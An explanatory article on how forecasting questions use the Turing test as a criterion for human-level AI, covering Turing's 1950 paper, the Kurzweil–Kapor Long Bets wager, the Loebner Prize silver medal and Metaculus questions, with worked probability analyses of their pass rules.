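# The Turing test as a criterion for human-level AI in forecasting questions

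## The Turing test and what a forecasting question needs from it

In the Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, calling it the imitation game, to help address the question of whether machines can think. Since the early 2000s, forecasters have also used it in predicting when AI will reach human level, meaning roughly that it matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. A bet or forecast on this needs an event that an outsider can check, and several of the best-known ones use a hard version of the Turing test, with hours of conversation, judges who do their best to expose the machine, and sometimes images and sound as well as text.

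### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. He thought that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean surveying how people use the words, as in a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd.

Turing first described the game with three human players. A man and a woman sit in one room and a judge sits in another, and they communicate by teleprinter so that the judge can't hear their voices. The judge tries to work out which of the two is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and most accounts since have treated the test as machine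 against human. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, argues that the man–woman game is still part of the scoring, because it provides the error rate that the machine has to match.

Turing used typed answers to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, so a machine isn't penalized for lacking skin or a voice. The judge can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a mate in a chess ending, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving an answer that is 100 too low. Turing presumably intended the error, since a fast, correct answer would give a machine away.

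Turing treated passing the imitation game as evidence of thinking, not as a definition of it. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly at the game for that reason, so failing would not show that a machine can't think.

The paper also contains a forecast, which people often mistake for the rule of the test. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would fool the judge at least 30% of the time. This was a guess about computing around the year 2000, made in a passage where he states his own beliefs before answering objections. He never wrote that a machine reaching those figures would have passed. The Stanford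 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. The confusion led to claims that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition.

In a BBC radio discussion two years after the paper, Turing gave a much longer horizon. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, reports that he expected it to take at least 100 years, until 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This need not conflict with his earlier prediction, which was for a five-minute test with an average judge and a modest rate of error. But it means Turing expected a test without those limits to take at least half a century longer to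 pass.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question consists of a claim about the future and a set of resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine the answer. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and combines predictions, compares these criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Its example of a poor question is "When will the United States collapse?" A better one would be about the country's score in a named report for a named year.

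On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, and they follow its resolution criteria, not the background text. If neither yes nor no fits, they resolve the question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Nobody gets a score in either case. Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. That is enough time to look up a published result but not to organise a Turing test, so a question about one depends on somebody else running it.

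Questions about AI mostly come in two forms. A binary question has a yes-or-no answer, usually with a deadline, and each forecaster gives a probability. In a date question, each forecaster assigns probabilities to possible dates. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a community median, giving recent ones more weight. For a date question, the combined forecast gives the event an even chance of coming before or after the median date.

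Both forms appeared side by side on the site in September 2025. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a binary question about a bet that inventor Ray Kurzweil and software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made in 2002, stood at 85%. A date question about a long test with expert participants had a median of 11 April 2029. That forecast was less precise than a single day suggests, because the range ran from September 2026 to December 2033.

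Manifold is a prediction market where people trade shares using mana, a play currency that Manifold does not convert to cash, instead of stating probabilities. In a yes/no market each winning share pays one unit, so a price of 0.60 implies a 60% chance. Any user can open a market and word it as loosely or strictly as they like. According to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*, the person who opened the market usually resolves it too, although the company can overrule or cancel. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, for instance, resolves to yes only if the foundation that administers the bet announces Kurzweil as the winner, so traders are forecasting that announcement and only indirectly whether a machine will pass the test.

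That foundation is the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, and it hosts the bet on its site Long Bets. Users post predictions that run for at least two years, and Long Now Foundation (2013) explains that a prediction becomes a bet when someone challenges it, with real money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, each side puts up at least $200, the odds are always even, and there are no partial wins. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive and agree. Even odds keep the contract simple but make the bet a poor forecast, because it suggests that the two bettors put the probability on opposite sides of 50% but doesn't show how far from 50% either of them was.

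### Why question writers chose the Turing test

The question "When will AI reach human level?" has the same fault as the question about the collapse of the United States. AI abilities arrive unevenly, so a program can beat every living chess player and be useless at planning a holiday, and there is no agreed point at which the mixture counts as human-level. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the AI systems of 2035 and still disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived. Their forecasts would differ partly because they were answering different questions, and no later event could show who had been right. They need to agree in advance on something observable to stand in for the arrival of human-level AI. Turing made much the same substitution in 1950, when he replaced a vague question with a game that has a result.

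The most obvious alternative to the Turing test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, describe most current benchmarks as narrow and static, which raises the worry that a high score reflects memorised answers. The Turing test is more flexible and interactive, and judges can probe wherever they suspect a weakness. This matters for a question that has to stay open for ten or thirty years. Developers can train for a list of tasks drawn up in 2020, which records what seemed hard at the time, but a judge in 2029 can ask about last week's news or test for whatever weaknesses systems have by then. The question writer also doesn't have to define "human level", because the test includes a human for comparison.

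Turing needed only the inference from passing the test to thinking. A forecaster who treats the date of the first pass as the date of human-level AI must assume both that a system that passes is human-level and that a human-level system will take the test and pass it soon after it exists. Philosophers have disputed the first assumption since the 1950s. The second depends partly on whether anyone will pay for the test and whether the system's developer will enter it.

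### The choices that every version must make

Turing left most of the details open. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that he neither set a time limit for the game nor required one, and that he did not say how many games should be played. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, adds that he did not specify how sophisticated the judges and the human participants should be. Anyone who writes a forecasting question based on the test has to fill at least six such gaps.

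- Length. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, with a limit of five minutes, the median conversation ran to eight messages. That is enough for small talk. Over two hours a judge can return to an earlier answer and check it for consistency, or teach the participant a new game and see whether the lesson sticks.
- The judges' expertise. Turing's forecast was about an average judge. A judge who studies how current AI systems fail knows where to push, and a test whose judges and human participants all have that knowledge goes by the name of an informed test.
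- The instructions to the confederates, the hidden humans against whom the machine competes. In Turing's game the human helps the judge, and he thought truthful answers were probably the best way to do it. A confederate who clowns about or pretends to be a robot does the machine's work for it. The choice of person matters as well: the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the confederate's age or command of the language can make the machine's task easier or harder.
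- The media. Turing allowed only text. Once participants can exchange pictures and sound, the machine also has to see, hear and speak convincingly, and some of the line he drew between physical and intellectual capacities goes.
- The number of judges, and whom each of them meets. In a three-party test the judge compares one machine directly with one human. In the 1952 broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing described a jury whose members question one hidden participant at a time, and he saw the risk that jurors afraid of being fooled would answer "machine" every time. Small panels are also at the mercy of luck. Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, independently of the others. It will fool at least two judges out of three about 22% of the time, but at least five out of nine only about 10% of the time. If its makers can book five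 separate sessions with panels of three, the chance of at least one success rises to about 70%.
- The pass rule, the condition on the verdicts under which the machine counts as having passed. Some writers take the 30% from Turing's forecast. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human, and others again go back to the man–woman game and require the judge to err as often as in that.

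The pass rule alone can reverse a result. In one part of their study, Jones and Bergen entered two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, in five-minute three-party games with little more than an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of its games and LLaMa in 38%, so they made the right identification 64% and 62% of the time. Both models pass if the rule is Turing's forecast that judges will be right no more than 70% of the time, but both fail if a machine must win at least half its games.

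## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on a two-hour test by 2029

Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor made the Long Now Foundation's first bet, and its rules specify many details that Turing left open. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kurzweil challenged him. The $20,000 at stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

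Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor over a period of months. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test*, a computer counts as having demonstrated human-level intelligence if the judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. By agreeing to this, Kapor accepted, at least for the purposes of the bet, that a computer that passed would have human-level AI. He doubted that any machine would pass by 2029.

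### The rules

A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or nominate someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third to represent the middle ground. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent his views.

The committee picks three judges and three confederates, who should be strangers to the judges. Whoever calls for the test supplies one computer. Each judge then interviews each of the four candidates for two hours in a text chat. A trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, eight per judge, and a session, which consists of at least three trials, takes at least 72 hours.

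The confederates are told to respond in as human a way as possible, but both they and the computer may lie, including by inventing a life story. The computer could hardly compete otherwise, since it has no human past to describe. This rule also makes judging harder, because a confederate who invents a past and then contradicts it will look like a machine.

Everyone involved except the computer must be human, which the rules define as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, with no genetic enhancement and no help from machine intelligence, whether through an implant or an external computer. Taken literally, this might exclude anyone who has ever used a computer to think, so the committee will presumably read it as a ban on such help during the test. Even under that reading, a judge could not run a transcript through software that detects machine-written text. The computer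 can be any nonbiological system, including one that simulates neurons, as long as it contains no living ones.

The rules don't specify how expert the judges must be. Kapor assumes "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil assumes a competent one, but the rules leave the choice of judges and their instructions to the committee's best judgment. A panel of AI researchers and a panel of retired schoolteachers would both be acceptable, and they would probably set very different tests.

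### How a perfect imitation would fare

At the end of a trial each judge does two things. The judge marks every candidate as human or machine, and also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer has to satisfy a rule about each:

- The verdict rule: at least two of the three judges must mark the computer as human.
- The rank rule: the computer's median rank, the middle one of the three it receives, must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three confederates.

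To gauge how demanding the verdict rule is, suppose a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, so the judges can only guess. If each judge independently marks exactly one of the four candidates as the machine, each has a 3/4 chance of choosing a human. The probability that all three choose a human is (3/4)³ = 27/64, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × (3/4)² × 1/4, also 27/64. The computer therefore satisfies the rule with probability 54/64, or about 84%.

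That figure depends on each judge naming exactly one machine, which the general rules don't require. If suspicious judges each marked two of the four candidates as machines, the same computer would satisfy the verdict rule only half the time. If they marked three, its chance would fall to about 16%. The verdict rule doesn't compare the computer with the confederates, so a panel can fail the computer while also failing most of the humans. Turing saw a similar danger in 1952, that juries would answer "machine" every time without proper thought. The committee could remove most of the problem by telling the judges there is exactly one machine.

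The rank rule does make the comparison. Whatever the judges decide, the two candidates with the best median ranks will each equal or beat at least two of the others. At least two of the four therefore always meet the standard, and a computer indistinguishable from the rest has at least an even chance of being one of them. Ties improve its chances a little. If three judges rank the candidates at random, exactly two meet the standard in seven cases out of nine. In the remaining cases, a tie lets in a third candidate and occasionally the fourth. On average 2.25 of the four qualify, so the computer's chance is 9/16, or about 56%.

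The computer must pass both rules, but the verdict rule makes the test no harder if each judge identifies as the machine whichever candidate he or she ranked least human. The computer then fails the verdict rule only if at least two judges rank it last. In that case its median rank is 1, the lowest possible, and all three confederates have higher medians, so it fails the rank rule too. A perfect imitation therefore passes a trial about 56% of the time and fails the rest by chance alone.

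A session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how to combine them. If the trials are independent, the perfect imitator has a 92% chance of passing at least one of three, a 59% chance of passing a majority and an 18% chance of passing all of them. The wording slightly favours the reading that one pass is enough, since it defines a pass by the votes at the end of one set of interviews and makes Kurzweil the winner if a computer passes "as described above". But it's hard to see why the rules would require at least three trials if one pass were enough. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before 2029 if he finds the money for them, and if one pass is enough, each session would give him several more chances. The committee would have to decide how to combine the trials, and its decision could make the same machine very likely to win or likely to lose.

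### Kapor's argument from experience

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both mainly required storing and recalling facts. He thought the Turing test was far harder because, although the participants exchange only text, the judge can ask about art, science, personal history or relationships, and can draw odd analogies between them.

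Kapor argued that people's bodies, physical surroundings and emotions shape how they think and what they are able to think. In his view, a computer has no senses or feelings and so cannot have human experiences. He understood Kurzweil's plan to be for the computer to learn about those experiences from books, but he held that most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it fully into words. A machine that had scanned a whole library would still lack what nobody had written down, and a determined judge would find the gap by asking about it.

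Kapor also argued from the history of AI. Early programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems had raised hopes that later work did not meet. In the 1980s investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules within a narrow field, and lost much of the money when the systems proved brittle. He suspected that the comparison of the brain to a computer would be abandoned, as the older comparison to a telephone switchboard had been. Researchers knew little about how hormones regulate emotion and, through emotion, thinking, so he saw no reason to assume that information processing fully explained the mind.

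### Kurzweil's argument from language and the brain

Kurzweil agreed that the test was broad but drew the opposite conclusion about its value. Written language can express human thought at every level, and a judge can change subjects quickly enough to touch on almost anything people know. He therefore believed that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would let a machine pass a properly designed test.

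Kurzweil argued that both the hardware and the software would be ready by 2029. He estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected conventional chips to reach that speed before 2020. He considered software the harder problem and expected researchers to solve it by reverse-engineering the brain, region by region. They had already modelled about two dozen of several hundred regions, and he thought that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the connections between neurons up close. He expected engineers to then build a machine on the same principles and educate it by having it read all of human literature and millions of websites.

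In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, a rejoinder from that April, Kurzweil (2002) agreed with Kapor about expert systems and about the importance of emotion, which he considered the most complex thing the brain handles. He set aside the question of whether a machine would really be conscious, since the test measures only performance. He thought Kapor's best point was that most experience isn't book learning, and he answered that future machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people and by watching them over the web.

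### How the two arguments have aged

Kapor's assumption that tacit knowledge is absent from text has held up poorly. Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, and they can talk fluently about grief, embarrassment or the smell of a wet dog. People may never write down everything they know about such things, but they write about them constantly, and a model can learn a great deal from billions of indirect mentions. It also needs to learn less than Kapor supposed, because the test requires it to talk about experience as people do, and that talk is mostly conventional. His claim about the determined judge survives, because two hours of probing by someone who knows where to look might find a gap that a five-minute chat doesn't reveal.

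Kurzweil was closer on the outcome but wrong about how it would come about. The largest supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power well before 2020, and he was right to warn that the software would be harder. But the software didn't come from brain scans, by blood-cell-sized scanners or any other kind. It came from training on enormous amounts of text, the reading stage that Kurzweil had placed last and Kapor had singled out for failure. Neither man seems to have expected that a system could learn to converse from text without anyone first working out how the brain does it.

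Kurzweil argued in 2002 that defending an invented life is harder than describing a real one, so a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass. He returned to this in an interview published in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025). A machine that did four days' work in 40 seconds would reveal that it was a machine, so it has to "dumb itself down", and he thought current systems were still not good enough at maintaining a consistent personality. If he is right, a machine could match people at every intellectual task and still fail the wager's test. The first pass would then come after human-level AI, and a win for Kapor would be weak evidence that human-level AI had not arrived.

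### The Goostman episode

When the University of Reading announced in June 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, people from around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning the bet. He replied that the congratulations were premature.

Kurzweil objected that the program posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language wasn't English, which excused ignorance and clumsy phrasing and so restricted the conversation in practice. He also objected that the chats reportedly lasted five minutes, too short to keep naive judges from being fooled. When he tried the program himself and asked how many marbles were in a bowl containing two plus two, it replied that it had forgotten the exact number. He told it that he lived in the capital of the United States, then in the capital of the country that put a man on the moon, and then in the capital of the country that built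 the Great Wall. The program's replies didn't register the change from Washington to Beijing, and it later said that he still hadn't told it where he lived.

Kapor took the same view. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, he answered "Not at all". Kapor had no reason to concede, but Kurzweil's refusal to claim the win is notable because he stood to gain from it.

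The wager's scoring rules alone would not reliably stop such a program. A machine that fools each judge with probability 1/3, about Goostman's rate in 2014, has about a 26% chance of satisfying the verdict rule in a single trial and about a 59% chance of satisfying it at least once in three trials. The rank rule would stop some of those passes. Most of the protection comes from the two-hour interviews, in which a program like Goostman could not have kept up its success rate. Kurzweil has continued to insist on a long test. In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he doubted that even 15 minutes would be enough.

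Kurzweil had predicted episodes like this in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected a period of premature claims that informed observers would debunk, and thought that most people would agree a machine had passed only long after one really had. In the 2025 interview he said that this period would last about five years and had begun, since some people already believed that language models could pass. He expected everyone to believe it by 2029.

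### Forecasts on the bet

Kurzweil was still predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 in a January 2026 episode of the *Moonshots* podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He doubted that people would be convinced in 2026 but thought they might be in 2027 or 2028. In May 2026 the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported, in *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, that he still expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and thought the date might be conservative.

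Kurzweil told TWiT that his AGI and Turing test forecasts were the same prediction, but they set different standards. By AGI he means a single system that can do what experts in every field can do, while the wager only requires a machine to seem as human as three people the committee chooses.

Forecasters have disagreed more about the bet itself. The Metaculus question, open since May 2020, was still at 85% in late October 2025 and again on 9 November, with 525 forecasters. Manifold's traders were much less confident. A copy of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* from that November lists two markets, one at 52% on whether an AI will pass the test by the end of 2029 and one at 55% with the same title as the Metaculus question. By 10 June 2026 the first market had risen to 54%, with 985 traders, according to *Markets by Daniel Reeves*.

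A gap of some 30 points is large for two forecasts of supposedly the same event. Part of it may come from how Manifold works. A trader who believes Metaculus can buy a share at 0.54 that he thinks is worth 0.85, but his money may be tied up until 2030 while other markets pay out sooner, so the price can stay too low. Traders may also be thinking harder about the formalities. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one argues that nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, so Kurzweil would lose under the letter of the rules. Others think it most likely that one of the two men will concede without any test. The Metaculus figure makes more sense as an estimate of whether some AI could pass by 2029 if someone ran the test, and the Manifold figure as an estimate of whether a pass will be recorded.

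Neither number should be treated as precise. In November 2025, another Manifold market gave a 56% chance that the price on the bet would rise above 80% by the end of 2026. A sound price should equal the average of the prices that may follow it, and a 56% chance of reaching 80% accounts for about 45 points of the bet's 52% price. For both markets to be right, the price would have to average about 16% in the cases where it didn't reach 80%. Traders would therefore have to expect the bet to be nearly decided within 14 months, but after seven months the price had moved by two points.

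## The Loebner silver medal and Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus used an existing test for several of its AI questions, which refer to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began staging Turing tests in 1991. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own test, so someone will have to find judges and confederates to run it.

### A contest with three medals

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up the prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, with the computer scientist Stuart Shieber as one of the referees. Shieber recalls in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the organisers thought no program had the slightest chance in an open conversation, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and forbade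 the judges to use "trickery or guile".

The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computer science. Equipment failures removed two of the four human confederates and caused a delay that cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight remaining participants from least to most human, then drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

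Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges thought it was human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which Shieber considered a style rather than a topic. A whimsical program can hardly give a wrong answer, because any nonsense it produces counts as whimsy. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program as a computer, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules didn't allow this. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

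Loebner had set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. After critics objected that the test was too shallow, he added a requirement to handle images and sound, and the prize came to have three levels. The bronze medal went to the most humanlike program each year and came with $4,000 by 2011. The silver medal, worth $25,000, was for a program that could fool half the judges in a text conversation, as the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported. The gold medal and the $100,000 required images and sound as well, and the contest was to end once somebody won them, but nobody ever won silver or gold. Wakefield (2015), covering that year's final for the BBC, described the rules differently, saying the $100,000 was for fooling half the judges.

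In 1991, Weintraub's program had already met the silver medal standard of fooling half the judges. The share of judges fooled means little unless we also know how long they had and what they could ask.

### From five minutes to twenty-five

The contest dropped the restriction on topics in 1995, but the length of the conversations kept changing. Judges had five minutes with each participant in 2003, at least 20 minutes with each human–machine pair from 2004 to 2007, and five minutes again in 2008 and 2009. From 2010 until the last traditional final in 2018, each judge had 25 minutes with one program and one human side by side.

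The best-known near miss after the topic restriction ended came in 2008, a year with short rounds, when a program called Elbot fooled three of 12 judges (25%). Programs did much worse in longer rounds. In 2011 four judges each met all four finalists, and University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) records that none of the programs fooled anyone. Four schoolboys on a junior panel also identified the machine every time, though they had only ten minutes per round. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent and a judge in 2015, said halfway through that spotting the program was easier than he had imagined. He found it harder to keep talking for 25 minutes once he knew which one it was.

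The scoring rule alone wouldn't have prevented a program from winning the silver medal, which required fooling at least two of the four judges. Judges could only guess about a perfect imitation, so it would win with a probability of only 11/16, or about 69%. A program that fooled each judge 25% of the time, like Elbot, would win about 26% of the time. If all four finalists were that good and their results were independent, at least one would win silver in about 70% of contests. No program did in nine years of 25-minute rounds, which suggests that the finalists' chance of fooling a judge was far below 25%.

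Few AI researchers liked the contest. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called it a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that Minsky had become a co-sponsor. Shieber objected more constructively, comparing the contest with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which an engineer's team won in 1977, 18 years after it was announced. He argued that the Kremer prize worked because its purpose was clear and the task was just beyond what people could already do. Passing the Turing test was so far out of reach in 1991 that entrants had more to gain from tricks than from research.

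Many of those tricks came from ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned the user's own sentences into replies. Hutchens, who entered two programs in the 1996 contest and won, explained his approach in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997). Shieber had not changed his mind by the time of the Goostman affair, when his *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) called the Loebner Prize "ill-conceived" and traced Goostman's methods back to ELIZA too.

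In 2019 the organisers replaced the judges and confederates with members of the public, who knew they were talking to chatbots. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won for a record fifth time, and by 2020 the contest was reportedly defunct. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, so the contest ended just as programs appeared that might have seriously competed for the silver medal. Its long history of failures involves older chatbots and provides almost no evidence about language models.

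### Three questions about the silver test

By December 2024, 791 forecasters had answered Metaculus's question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* The community put the chance at 60%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 40% to 75%. The question had closed by then but had not been resolved. It is unclear whether Metaculus has since resolved it.

A narrower Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), opened on 24 September 2021, when there was apparently no longer a contest to award the medal. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous 33 days after it opened.

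The third question, Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), is how long it will then take to develop AGI. In late 2025, the median forecast among its 41 forecasters was 1.3 years. They evidently saw a pass as a sign that AGI was close, but not that it had arrived.

### The four conditions for "weakly general" AI

The best known of the questions built on the silver medal combines it with three other tasks. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for the date on which somebody publicly announces a system that meets all four conditions. (Anthony is the username of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus.) The tasks are supposed to be easy for a typical college graduate:

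- The system can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for instance, the system has to work out that "it" is the trophy.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT. As The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains, it must work from pictures of the exam and without explicit training for it.
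- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that one program has to have all four abilities and be able to explain what it is doing. A developer therefore can't qualify by attaching a game-playing program to a chatbot. Without this requirement, the question would only be about when the last of four separate milestones would be reached. The requirement lets the four tasks serve as a sample of a much wider range of abilities, on the theory that a single system that can do four such different things can probably do many others.

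### Which conditions AI had met by 2026

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, posted that the Atari game was the only test left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

Mollick slightly overstated GPT-3's performance, which was just short of 90% on the original schemas when it came out. Later systems have passed 90%, so the shortfall matters little. The SAT claim is essentially correct. GPT-4's reported scores were well above the 75th percentile, and current models easily read exam pages as images. A strict administrator could still object that models trained on much of the web have seen many SAT problems, and it would be hard to prove that none of this exposure amounted to training for the exam.

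The three achievements also belong to three different models, while the question requires a single system. A newer general-purpose model can usually do what its predecessors did, and can also explain its answers, so one model might meet every condition. But somebody has to show this for a particular model, and separate results from different models are not enough.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player has to climb, jump and collect keys for a long time before scoring anything. Such programs had explored the game's rooms before Aguirre wrote the question, but researchers commonly trained them on billions of frames. He allows 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. A general-purpose model has an advantage because its training already covers what keys and locked doors are for. A 2026 model may be able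 to meet the condition if somebody set up the game and kept a proper log, but there is little reward for doing so. The condition could therefore be fairly easy even though, as Mollick claimed in February, it had not yet been met.

### Whether five minutes is enough for silver

GPT-4.5's claim to the silver condition rests on five-minute games in which judges chose it over the real person more often than not when it was instructed to play a particular persona. One argument for counting these games is that the Loebner contest planned equally short conversations in 2009, when the silver medal was on offer. *Our love was real!* (2009), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces that year's appeal for confederates, which promised them five minutes with each judge. Another argument is that the condition refers to a type of test and doesn't specify a length.

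When Aguirre wrote the silver condition in January 2020, every traditional final since 2010 had used 25-minute rounds, and a forecaster who looked up the rules would have found that format. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the 2018 final as its model. In that final, each program faced four judges for 25 minutes each, 100 minutes in all, though the judges divided their attention between the program and a human. The post argues that silver is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to expose the machine.

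The contest's confederates were also trying to win, which made the machine's task harder. Volunteers in 2009 were asked to prove "just how human they are". The writer Brian Christian, who took part that year, described his task in The Atlantic (2011) as convincing the judges that he was human.

The LessWrong post reported that even an unpractised judge could usually spot a bot within two minutes in an online guessing game, which is no longer a safe assumption. Worswick had pointed out after his 2018 win that a program that gives the exact population of Norway is useful but not humanlike. The post predicted that an ordinary system would fail for this reason, but that fine-tuning or better instructions would probably fix the problem. GPT-4.5 behaved much as predicted, since it won most of its games only when it had a persona.

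Five-minute games probably don't satisfy the condition as a forecaster in 2020 would have understood it. They show that a model can sustain an ordinary conversation, but the silver test of the 2010s gave judges five times as long to find something a program couldn't do. The word "reliably" makes the condition stricter still, since one good session with a panel of four could easily be luck.

### A date that stayed two years away

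The Decoder reported the question's earlier medians in 2023, and Metaculus supplies the later ones.

| Time of forecast | Community median | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | 2½ years |
| December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | 2½ years |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2 years |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 2 years |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1 year |

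The median date moved more than 16 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, as language models improved. It then moved later almost as fast as time passed. Another reading, which Metaculus published in the first half of 2026 or shortly before, was as late as 23 June 2028. The latest median, from about 1,800 forecasters, is the first since the 2022–2023 shift to bring the event clearly closer. Metaculus still showed a wide spread, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

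In hindsight, forecasters were too optimistic in 2023. The Metaculus community then gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by July 2024, which the LessWrong author found hard to imagine, and the date passed without it. A median forecast date can keep moving later without the forecasters having made a mistake. If an event has a 25% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened before, its median date is always about 2.4 years away. Such an event also has a 45% chance of not happening between mid-2023 and March 2026, so the wait alone was not very surprising.

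Oddly, the forecast date stayed about as far away while the systems improved so much. If ability had been the main obstacle, each better model should have brought the date closer. Forecasters also don't seem to have regarded either of the disputed conditions as the main obstacle. In December 2024 they gave the silver test a 60% chance by 2026, but gave all four conditions together only a 25% chance by the end of October 2025. In May 2025 the median on Metaculus's *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was 29 January 2026, more than a year before the date forecasters gave for weakly general AI, even though the question allows less than 30 minutes to learn the game, a much stricter limit than 100 hours. Different people answered these questions, and some of them may not have updated their forecasts for years. Still, the pattern makes sense if forecasters were waiting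 mainly for somebody to demonstrate all the abilities in one system.

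## A two-hour test with images and audio as one condition among four

In August 2020, seven months after the "weakly general" question, Metaculus opened a harder one. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also asks when a single system will meet four conditions, but its Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and a model car task replaces the Atari game. The question's web address contains the words "date of artificial general intelligence", and people often quote the median answer as a forecast of AGI.

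### What the system has to do

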